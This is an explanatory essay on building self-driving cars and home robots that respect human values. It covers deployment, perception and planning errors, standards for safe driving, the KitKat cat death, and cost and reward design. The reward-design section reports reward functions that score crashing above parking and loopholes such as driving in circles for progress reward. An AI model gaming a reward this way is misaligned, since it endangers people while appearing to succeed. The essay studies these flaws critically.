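# Building self-driving cars and home robots that respect human values: the hard problems met in practice

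## The machines in use and what it means for them to respect human values

Self-driving cars and home robots move among people without anyone steering each movement. A self-driving car carries passengers or goods on public roads, and a home robot cleans, fetches or tidies inside a private house. People expect them to do more than finish the trip or chore. They expect the car to leave a cyclist some room and to stop where a passenger can get out safely, and the robot to handle a wedding glass more carefully than a plastic cup. Value alignment is the work of making a machine's behaviour fit what the people it serves or affects want and are owed.

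A robotaxi serves its passengers, but it also affects the pedestrians it passes and the drivers behind it. A passenger in a hurry may want the car to roll through a stop sign, while the people on the crossing have a right to a full stop. Engineers face a value conflict when no available action satisfies every goal or rule the makers gave the machine.

### What is on the road and in the home

Robotaxis are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Each runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. These limits, called its operational design domain, are the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The domain can be small. At the time of *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021), Waymo, the former Google project, was running cars without drivers in about 50 square miles of Chandler,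 Arizona. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas across the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars had been using freeways in five of them until the company, after a ban in California, stopped all freeway driving. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). By Waymo's own count, they crash less often than human drivers do.

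Far more people own a car with driver-assistance software, which can steer, brake and keep its distance while a human driver stays responsible. The industry's scale of automation runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, a car that needs no driver anywhere. Driver assistance is level 2, and Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. Product names obscure this difference. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) points out that the "Full Self-Driving" package Tesla sells to ordinary buyers is not fully self-driving. Tennant and Stilgoe observed that drivers often take on responsibility for such features with no training and no clear idea of their limits.

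The most common home robot is still the robot vacuum, which only cleans floors and needs its owner to pick things up first. General-purpose home robots are much further behind. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that buyers around the world installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but that only a few thousand do useful work and most of the others went to entertainment. This is one businessman's guess, reported in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a page for investors.

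The best-known humanoid meant for homes is NEO, a 30-kilogram robot from the Californian company 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *NEO Home Robot* in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, with first deliveries in 2026. Customers reserved 10,000 in five days. Six months later, 1X said in *NEO Factory* (2026) that the robots then leaving the production line were going mainly to its own staff for testing in their homes, and that some buyers would wait until after the end of 2026. In early October 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders, and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, treated its delivery dates as plans. It is unclear whether any paying customer has a NEO yet.

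It is also unclear how much of the housework the robot will do by itself. 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. For a chore it does not know, the owner books a session with a "1X Expert". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes how a person in a virtual-reality headset then moves the robot's body from a distance. This is remote operation, direct control of a machine's movements by someone elsewhere. In remote assistance, the distant person only gives advice, and the vehicle or robot keeps control of its own movements. According to the summary in Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*, NEO did nothing autonomously in the Wall Street Journal's test before the launch. A year later, the Russian magazine Computerra still described the operator in the headset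 as the catch in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch"). Besides affecting privacy, this arrangement means that much of the tact NEO shows around the house will at first come from the operator.

Figure, another Californian maker, has published a rough measure of what a humanoid can do unaided. Salvador reports that Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not trained in, and finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version without Figure's dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%. Finishing a chore is easier than doing it the way the household likes.

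### From sensing to planning

A Waymo engineer's talk, summarised by AI Engineer, divides driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception works out the current state of the world, prediction forecasts its future states, and planning chooses the turns, acceleration and steering. For example, a car driving down a city street might approach a bus stop where one person is standing at the kerb.

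Perception starts with the sensors. On a Waymo car, lidar (ranging by laser) measures the shape and distance of objects, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. A detailed map records the fixed features of the area. Software combines the sensor data and the map into a description of the scene, such as a bus shelter, a parked van, and a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and half a metre from the road.

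The prediction module then estimates what other road users will do next. This is hard because classifying someone as a pedestrian gives little indication of what they will do. One developer told Tennant and Stilgoe that the car needs to tell a pedestrian about to step off the kerb from one waiting for the bus, and that extra decimal places of certainty about the label didn't matter. The pedestrian's posture is some evidence, and so is a bus coming up behind.

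The planner comes last and chooses the next movements. It generates possible paths and speeds, scores each with a cost function, which is a formula that adds up what is bad about an action, and picks the one with the lowest total. (A reward function is the same idea with the sign reversed.) *FlowR2A*, a research planner from 2026, generates 60 candidate paths for each scene. At the bus stop, the candidates might include holding speed, slowing down, and moving out towards the centre line. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a separate layer of software checks the chosen path before the car follows it. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

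Loading a dishwasher takes the same three steps in different proportions. The robot has to find the edge of the top plate in a stack and notice the clear glass behind it. Its predictions are more about objects than people, such as whether the stack will slide or whether the glass will slip if the fingers close more gently. 1X (2026) says that NEO's "World Model" handles unfamiliar objects with a video model grounded in real-world physics. The robot then plans the order of work, its grip and its speed. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* reports that the company's robot learned, among other things, to separate stacked plates, turn a glass from one hand to the other and recover after a bad grip. But somebody's wooden-handled knives should never go in the dishwasher, and the robot can't learn that from the physics of the rack. Homes also vary more than streets do, with different objects in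 different places, as Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) stresses.

Some machines use a single network instead of three separate parts. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one network that takes in data from every sensor and outputs commands for every joint. Carmakers call the equivalent "end-to-end" driving, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo sees its competitors increasingly relying on it. Developers often train such networks by imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what people did in recorded examples. The network must still detect the person at the kerb, anticipate a step into the road and weigh the risk against the delay, but an engineer may not be able to look inside it and find the result of any one of these steps.

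### Seeing wrongly, predicting wrongly, weighing wrongly

Bad behaviour can therefore come from an error in perception, prediction or weighing. In a weighing error, the machine correctly perceives the scene and predicts what is likely to happen, but still chooses the wrong action. A toy calculation shows that these errors can look identical to a bystander.

Let *p* be the probability that a person at a bus stop steps out in front of the car, *H* the penalty the designers assign to hitting someone, and *D* the penalty they assign to the delay from slowing down. A planner that minimises the expected penalty slows when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/*H*. Suppose the true *p* is 1 in 1,000 and a sensible *H* is 10,000 times *D*. The car should then slow, because *p* is above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Any of three errors would have the same result,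 that the car passes the bus stop without slowing. The perception system might label the person a signpost, which reduces the estimate of *p* to almost nothing because signposts do not step out. The car might detect a person, but its prediction module might estimate *p* at 1 in 20,000. Or the estimate of *p* might be right, but the designers might have set *H* at only 500 times *D*, which raises the threshold to 1 in 500.

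Engineers with the car's logs can learn more than a bystander about why the car acted as it did, provided the software keeps its intermediate results. Waymo, which sells the rival design, objects to pure end-to-end driving partly because it is hard to find out how such a system reached a decision. The objection is valid despite Waymo's commercial interest.

Even with logs, engineers cannot always tell which part of the system was at fault, because an error in one part can cause errors in others. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a collision in which the car's perception system detected a pedestrian about six seconds before impact but kept changing the label among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label was unstable, neither the prediction module nor the planner produced a reasonable way to avoid the person. The fault began in perception, but six seconds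 was long enough that a planner that gave more weight to an unknown object in the road might still have braked.

*DrivingBench* (2026) ran into the same difficulty in tests where general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla through a course of traffic cones. Ten of 11 attempts ended with the human operator braking. In eight attempts the model misread the lane boundary, which *DrivingBench* classifies as a perception failure. These could also be classified as reasoning failures, because the models could see both lines of cones but made a wrong assumption, in one case that a cone's colour showed which side of the lane it marked. *DrivingBench* notes that a single failure can have several of the causes it lists, and that these compound. Waymo's example of a burning vehicle is similarly hard to classify. The lanes beside the fire may be clear, and a car could map them perfectly and drive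 through because it missed what a fire means. That could be called poor perception, poor prediction of the danger or too little weight on the danger.

Many engineers nevertheless think nearly all the difficulty lies in perception and prediction. This view is clearest in arguments about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle will kill. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* reports the view that a car with only deadly options left made its real mistake earlier. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), engineers and lawyers who work on the technology largely agree that the trolley problem is at best a distraction, partly because such situations are extremely rare.

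Trolley-style dilemmas are probably rare, but a self-driving car's planner weighs risk against delay at every bus stop. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, accepts that the trolley problem is a distraction but argues that other design choices, including the value functions, carry more moral weight. A World Economic Forum article (2018) adds that a small change in driving style works like a public policy once engineers apply it to every car. Even the quality of perception is partly a value choice, since someone has to decide how reliably a car must detect people before it may drive near them.

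Some technical evidence also suggests that better sensors alone will not make these machines safe. *FlowR2A* (2026) reports one failure in which perception missed a vehicle that came into view late, and another in which the planner had safe paths among its candidates but ranked an unsafe one above them. The paper considers the ranking the more promising thing to fix. That planner misapplied a standard its designers had got right, and more accurate ranking would not help a planner that faithfully applies a bad standard. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that once the car has detected a hazard correctly and in time, the remaining risk of an accident depends entirely on the driving policy, the part that decides how to respond. This result depends on the failure rates the modellers chose, and their "policy"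 combines prediction and weighing.

### The robot that cooks the cat

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the best-known example of a pure weighing error. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he imagines a badly designed domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner. The robot correctly perceives that the cat is a source of protein and correctly predicts that cooking it will produce dinner, but it does not understand that the cat's "sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value".

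Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* argues that no matter how accurate a machine's model of the world is, its decisions may look absurdly stupid to an ordinary person if its objective does not match human values. Russell adds that AI researchers had spent more than twenty years studying uncertainty in sensor readings but had almost completely neglected uncertainty about what people want. This may explain why engineers trained in the field look for faults in perception first.

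Russell drew an optimistic conclusion from the example of a home robot that cooks the cat. He argued that one such incident would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business, so makers have "very strong, near-term economic incentives" to get human values right long before anyone builds a machine cleverer than its owners. The machines now in use can test this prediction. It assumes that customers will notice the failure, that they will blame the maker or even the whole industry, and that the maker will know how to fix it. Customers would easily notice a cooked cat and blame the maker, but they may not notice that a car passes every bus stop slightly too fast, or blame the maker for it.

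Self-driving cars have already killed pets. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that a few deadly incidents involving animals prompted Waymo to publish an account of how its AI works, to try to win back trust. The company stayed in business and kept expanding.

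## Choosing the standard of behaviour

Judging whether a car gave too little weight to a cat or a cyclist requires a standard for how much weight is right. Engineers can turn that standard into a formula, but someone has to choose it first. Laws, ethics reports and research papers on driverless cars draw on five possible standards: traffic law as written, the conduct of a careful human driver, local custom, the preferences people state in surveys, and an ethical principle for sharing risk. Regulators usually combine several.

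### Traffic law

Regulators tend to start with traffic law because elected legislatures make it, anyone can look it up, and a police officer can usually tell when a car has broken it. In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let the police send a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when one of its driverless cars commits a moving violation (summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

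The law settles only part of how a car should drive. It sets a top speed for a residential street and leaves the driver to judge how much slower to go when children are playing on the pavement. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, self-driving cars don't have to obey traffic law perfectly. A car travels "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", and "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". Parliament left the transport secretary to decide what is acceptable.

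The California DMV has at least as much freedom. Its *Order to Adopt* requires the manufacturer of an ordinary-sized car to test it for at least 50,000 miles on public roads and describe its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The department must then find that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department can therefore ask for more as the technology improves, but residents can't look up how much risk it accepts.

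### The careful and competent driver

The British Parliament requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles designed to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely.

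The government's ten draft principles, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the standard at that of a careful human driver. Britain's law commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier put forward two alternatives: a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a car that is safer overall than the average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the careful driver is a higher standard than the average one. Members of the public who discussed the standard in six government workshops were more willing to accept it once they understood this.

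A number of respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the "careful and competent driver" standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired or distracted. The department replies that a higher standard would delay cars that might save lives, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard, and that nobody has defined a higher one. The last argument is weak, because the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Most respondents could only list behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and slowing down in bad weather, and the department based its principles on those. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise definition for automated lane-keeping, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

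Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years, and because crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles, so a small trial fleet could go years without a fatal crash and prove very little. An examiner can check how a car behaves before it goes into service. But the department is assuming that a car that behaves like a careful driver will crash as rarely as one, and the first real check on that will be the yearly fleet reports the Act requires.

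The relevant part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

### Local custom

People predict what a car will do from how cars in their area usually behave. A driverless car that ignores local habits can surprise them even when it obeys every law. One respondent in Britain also warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers to drive aggressively. Under the draft principles, cars should therefore behave in ways that other road users understand and that suit the territory where they operate.

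Drivers habitually break some laws, so custom alone is a bad standard. Under the British draft, when a developer compares its car with human drivers or uses data from them, those drivers should come from comparable places and be sober, attentive and law-abiding. A car in Glasgow may therefore copy how local drivers merge, but not the speeding of some of them. The car won't always be predictable, because people around it may expect it to break the law as local drivers do.

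### What people say they want

Another option is to ask the public. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put crash dilemmas to 1,928 Americans in six online surveys. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants judged it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, about 23% of participants approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian.

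The participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and hoped other people would buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them and their families. In the last survey, 393 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a driverless car. The median was 59 with no regulation, and 21 if the government required cars to make such sacrifices. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that this law would deter so many buyers that more people would die in ordinary crashes.

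The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse drew the opposite lesson in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. They argued that if every buyer chooses the car that best protects its occupants, more people will die overall than if all cars treated people inside and outside impartially, and that only regulation can prevent this. The surveys can't settle the matter, since they recorded what people said about cars that nobody could yet buy. Robotaxis have also changed the question, because passengers don't choose the software. The company does, and it needs permission from a regulator who also answers to pedestrians.

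The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Each visitor saw 13 crashes, each with two possible outcomes. The crashes varied in nine ways, including whether those at risk were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports the results from 39.6 million decisions collected in 233 countries and territories.

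The clearest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for younger characters than for older ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a largely Asian group of countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group that included many Latin American countries. The website's visitors had chosen to take part, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, so they were not a representative sample of humanity.

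Even a perfect sample would leave two problems. The first is that a society may have no single set of preferences to find. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* that a society is better described by the value systems of its different groups than by one aggregate, which can misrepresent them all. They developed a method for finding such groups from people's choices and tested it on decisions about train journeys. A travel app could then offer each group a different route, but a car overtaking a cyclist can leave only one gap, even if the cyclist, the passenger and the driver behind would each prefer a different one.

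The other problem is that some popular preferences may be wrong to act on. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, issued 20 rules for driverless cars. The ninth prohibits any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable, but visitors to the Moral Machine wanted cars to favour the young. Awad and colleagues noted this conflict. They did not think public opinion had to decide the matter, but they expected that governments would need a good explanation for overriding it.

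The commission's rule is based on the equal dignity of persons, which German constitutional law protects even when a majority disagrees. A survey is still useful to a regulator who agrees with this principle, because it shows in advance which decisions the public will find hard to accept.

### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Besides being rare, such dilemmas are unrealistic. In the Moral Machine, the car correctly identifies everyone in front of it, and every option is certain to kill someone. A real car has only probabilities, can't tell a doctor from a burglar, and can nearly always brake. The German commission acknowledged in 2017 that no car had enough information to reliably compare the outcomes of different crashes. It concluded that nobody can program a car's response to genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question, and that designers should concentrate on making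 cars drive defensively so that they avoid such dilemmas. "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" is the headline of TUM's interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

Programmers can't avoid deciding how to divide risk between people. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) gives the example of a car travelling between a truck and a cyclist. If the car keeps slightly further from the truck, its passenger is safer and the cyclist is less safe. No single trip involves a dilemma, and most trips end with nobody hurt, but over millions of trips the car's position affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die. The same is true of how fast the car drives past a bus stop.

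This reply seems right, and it changes what the standard has to cover. The designers don't know who the victims will be, and the German commission thought this made a moral difference. It compared programming a car to minimise injuries with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest when the decision is made. The commission held that such programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others, but its members could not agree on what the car should do when all of those people are already in danger and it can save only some.

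### Dividing the risk

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), at the Technical University of Munich, present a working planner that distributes risk among people. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to every person nearby, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A path scores better if the total risk is low, the risk is spread equally and whoever would be worst off is protected. Risk to people who caused the danger counts for less. The planner also applies a maximum acceptable risk. The researchers tested it on about 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

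These principles can conflict. Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. If the robotaxi stays close to the cyclist, the probability of hitting them is 1 in 100,000, and the harm would be 0.7 on a scale where 1 is death. The cyclist's risk is the product of the two, 7 in a million. The table gives invented risks, in millionths, for this path and two others.

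| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| B: move out early | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| C: move out late and sharply | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Path A has the lowest total risk, but the cyclist carries most of it. Path B spreads the risk much more evenly. A planner that considered only equality would pick path C, which is worse than B for all three people, so equality makes sense only in combination with something else. One simple option is to score each path by its total risk plus the gap multiplied by a weight *w*. Path A then scores 9 + 6*w*, path B 11 + *w*, and path C 15. The planner takes the path with the lowest score, which is A if *w* is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 4, and C if it is higher.

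Measurements of the road cannot determine the right *w*. Over 100 million such overtakings, choosing B over A would reduce harm to cyclists by the equivalent of 300 deaths and increase harm to people in cars by the equivalent of 500. Someone who counts every life equally and looks only at the total will choose A. The argument for B is that the people in cars create nearly all the danger on the road and get the benefit of the trip, while the cyclist endangers hardly anyone. The German commission's ninth rule also favours B, since it forbids those who create traffic risks to sacrifice people who are not involved, though whether a cyclist in traffic counts as "not involved" is debatable.

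The answer also depends on how risky the road is today. Suppose that human drivers on this road expose the cyclist to a risk of 10 and the people in each car to a risk of 2. Path A then makes everybody safer than they are today, while path B lowers the cyclist's risk further but doubles the passenger's. Under the sixth of the British draft principles, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That wording favours path A when the comparison is with today's roads, even though A leaves the cyclist with seven times the passenger's risk. A regulator who wanted path B would have to write a rule about how the remaining risk is shared instead of how each group's risk changes.

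### KitKat

All these standards concern people. On the night of 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a liquor store on 16th Street in San Francisco and was popular with the neighbours. According to Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat* (2025), the company said the cat "darted under our vehicle" as the car pulled away after picking up passengers. Two witnesses told the paper that KitKat had sat in front of the stationary car for about seven seconds, then walked underneath it. The cat was heading for the pavement when the right rear tyre hit it.

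Waymo did not respond to Mission Local's request to see the car's video, though a video of the death came out in December. *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, attributes the death to a failure to detect the cat under the car, which would be an error of perception. But if the witnesses are right, the car had several seconds to notice the cat before it disappeared, and it could have detected the cat and still given it too little weight. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

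The law gives little guidance on how much importance the car should have given to a cat's safety. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop after injuring certain animals, including dogs, horses and goats, but not cats. The British draft principles don't mention animals. The German commission ruled that a car must accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to a person. It added that where no person is at risk, protecting the more highly developed animals should take priority over avoiding simple damage to property.

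Waiting for KitKat would have delayed the car's passengers by a few seconds. Neither of the German rules covers this case, because the car did not have to choose between the cat and a person or between the cat and a parked van. The Moral Machine doesn't help either, for the same reason. Its visitors spared cats least often of all the characters, even less often than criminals, but they were choosing between a cat and other victims, and most of them would presumably have waited ten seconds for a cat.

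The careful human driver is a more useful comparison. Several readers of Mission Local commented that hardly anyone checks for animals under the car before pulling out, so a driver who got in after the cat had gone underneath would have done nothing unusual by driving off. A driver who had watched it go under and drove off anyway would seem callous. A robotaxi is more like this second driver because its sensors are running before the passengers get in, and one could reasonably expect more of it than of most people. A standard based on human drivers will tend not to cover cases like this, in which the machine can detect what a human normally wouldn't notice.

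The standard also depends on whose interests count. Singer and Tse point out that all vertebrates can suffer, and ask whether cars should avoid animals and which ones. On their view, a stray matters as much as KitKat did. If only the loss to the owner and the neighbourhood counts, a pet matters more than a stray, and a rat hardly matters at all. Planners would need different instructions about pigeons under the two views, but under either one the car should have waited for KitKat.

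### Who has a say

KitKat's death quickly led to an argument about who should decide where driverless cars can operate. Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution asking the state to let counties vote on whether to allow them. Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) quotes her objection to corporations making choices about neighbourhoods "without our consent". A company needs permits from the DMV and the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers, but not approval from the city or county, according to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat* (2025).

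Philosophers and roboticists have also asked who may legitimately choose a robot's values when it is impractical for everyone to take part. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) lists this question among four obstacles to giving robots human values. It concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and that designers should aim for failures a society can accept. The remaining risk should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it later. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide on everyone else's behalf which failures are acceptable.

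Governments have chosen those people in different ways. Germany's commission had 14 members, including a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the national automobile club, a bishop and several professors. No member represented a cycling or pedestrian organisation, though many of the commission's rules concern the risks that cars impose on cyclists and pedestrians. The British Act requires the minister to consult bodies representing the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of principles.

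Local governments have their own reasons for wanting a say. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) includes congestion, accessibility and the safeguarding of passengers, as well as road danger, among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. A city also knows more than a national ministry about its own bus lanes and nightlife. But a car that crosses several districts in one trip can hardly change how it drives at every boundary, and a local vote can exclude it from places where disabled residents, who may have no say in the campaign, would benefit most. It would be reasonable to set safety rules nationally and let local governments control where and when the cars run. That division would not have helped KitKat, because the company that writes a car's software currently decides how long it waits for a cat.

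## Writing the standard into costs and ranked rules

A robotaxi will wait for a cat only if its software rates waiting above driving off. Engineers can give every kind of bad outcome a numerical penalty, called a cost, and have the planner choose the path with the lowest total. They can also rank the rules by importance, so that the planner breaks a minor rule rather than a major one. Either way, they have to write down how much each value matters.

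### Adding up the costs

A typical cost function adds up delay, discomfort, law-breaking and collision risk, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a delivery van is blocking a robotaxi's lane on a street with a solid centre line. The table gives invented figures for three options. The weights are 1 per second of delay, 2 per point of discomfort, 20 for crossing the line and 1 million for a collision.

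| Option | Delay (seconds) | Discomfort | Crosses the line | Collision probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 40 | 0 | no | 0 | 40 |
| Edge round it | 5 | 1 | yes | 2 in a million | 29 |
| Swing round it quickly | 1 | 3 | yes | 10 in a million | 37 |

With the original weights, the planner edges round the van. On the same street, it waits instead if the engineers either double the weight on crossing the line or multiply the weight on collisions by ten. Under the original weights, a collision counts as much as a million seconds of delay, or about eleven and a half days, and a traffic offence counts as much as 20 seconds. As with the weight on equal risk, the engineers can't use measurements to determine whether these weights are right.

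Changing the weights changes how the car drives. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a network that learns in simulation from a weighted sum of safety, rule-following, progress and comfort. Each simulated car gets random weights, so one network learns a range of driving styles. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the passenger ask for a fast or a comfortable ride and uses a different reward for each. The researchers set the values in the fast-driving reward by trial and error, keeping those they thought best balanced safety and efficiency.

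The weight on a goal also doesn't show how much that goal will influence a car that learns. In one common test score for driving software, progress along the route has 5/12 of the total weight. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) reports that progress is also one of the easier parts of the score to improve, so a network trained on the score tends to learn to favor progress.

### The price of a crash

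Many of these networks train by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn the most reward. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 10,000 points per crash. A parked car scores zero. A car that crashes every 11 kilometres earns 11,000 points between crashes and loses 10,000 at each one, so it outscores the parked car by 1,000 points every 11 kilometres. The break-even point is one crash every 10 kilometres. For parking to outscore any car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres, the engineers would have to raise the penalty to 1 billion points.

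Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could work out the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. In seven of those nine, the crash scored higher.

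They then calculated how rarely a car has to crash for driving to score better than parking under each of the nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 and still outscore a parked one. (The estimate for drunk teenagers combines the crash rate of that age group with a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol.) One of the nine was for a racing video game, so it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

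These comparisons are two of the eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues propose. A third is whether the reward has loopholes, such as letting a car drive in circles to keep collecting its reward for progress. A fourth is whether it encourages a driving habit instead of a good outcome. At least 13 of the 19 papers had rewards that did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The other four checks are warning signs: leaving out an outcome that matters, counting one twice, tuning the weights by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit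 only the test conditions.

A reasonable defence of low crash penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* found a milder version of this problem, in which a reward dominated by safety and by staying close to the expected end point kept the car too cautious. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The 2026 researchers do something similar, training first for progress and then for safety.

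The papers in the review date from 2017 to 2020 and describe experiments, not commercial services. They don't show that robotaxis accept such crash rates, since a simulated crash hurts nobody and a company can put a separate safety check between the planner and the wheels, as Waymo says it does. But the researchers published reward functions implying that a crash is worth something like ten kilometres of progress, which they surely did not believe. Outsiders can't run the same test on a commercial car unless the company discloses its weights.

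Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, which would at least make the price of each outcome easier to recognise. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would cost $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the car should accept a delay of up to about 35 minutes to avoid that risk. For outcomes without an official price, they suggest asking what people would pay. This is harder to defend, because rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid the same fright.

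Even progress is hard to define. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority, as a way to avoid weighing everything against everything else. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method for its cars. Each rule is a formula that gives zero when the car complies and a larger number for a worse violation.

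The formula has to measure how badly the car breaks the rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, it should count the seconds above the limit, or multiply them by the excess speed. If it gave 1 for any speeding at all, a car that had to speed up to escape danger would score no better for slowing down again. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy that reaches the person's body, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

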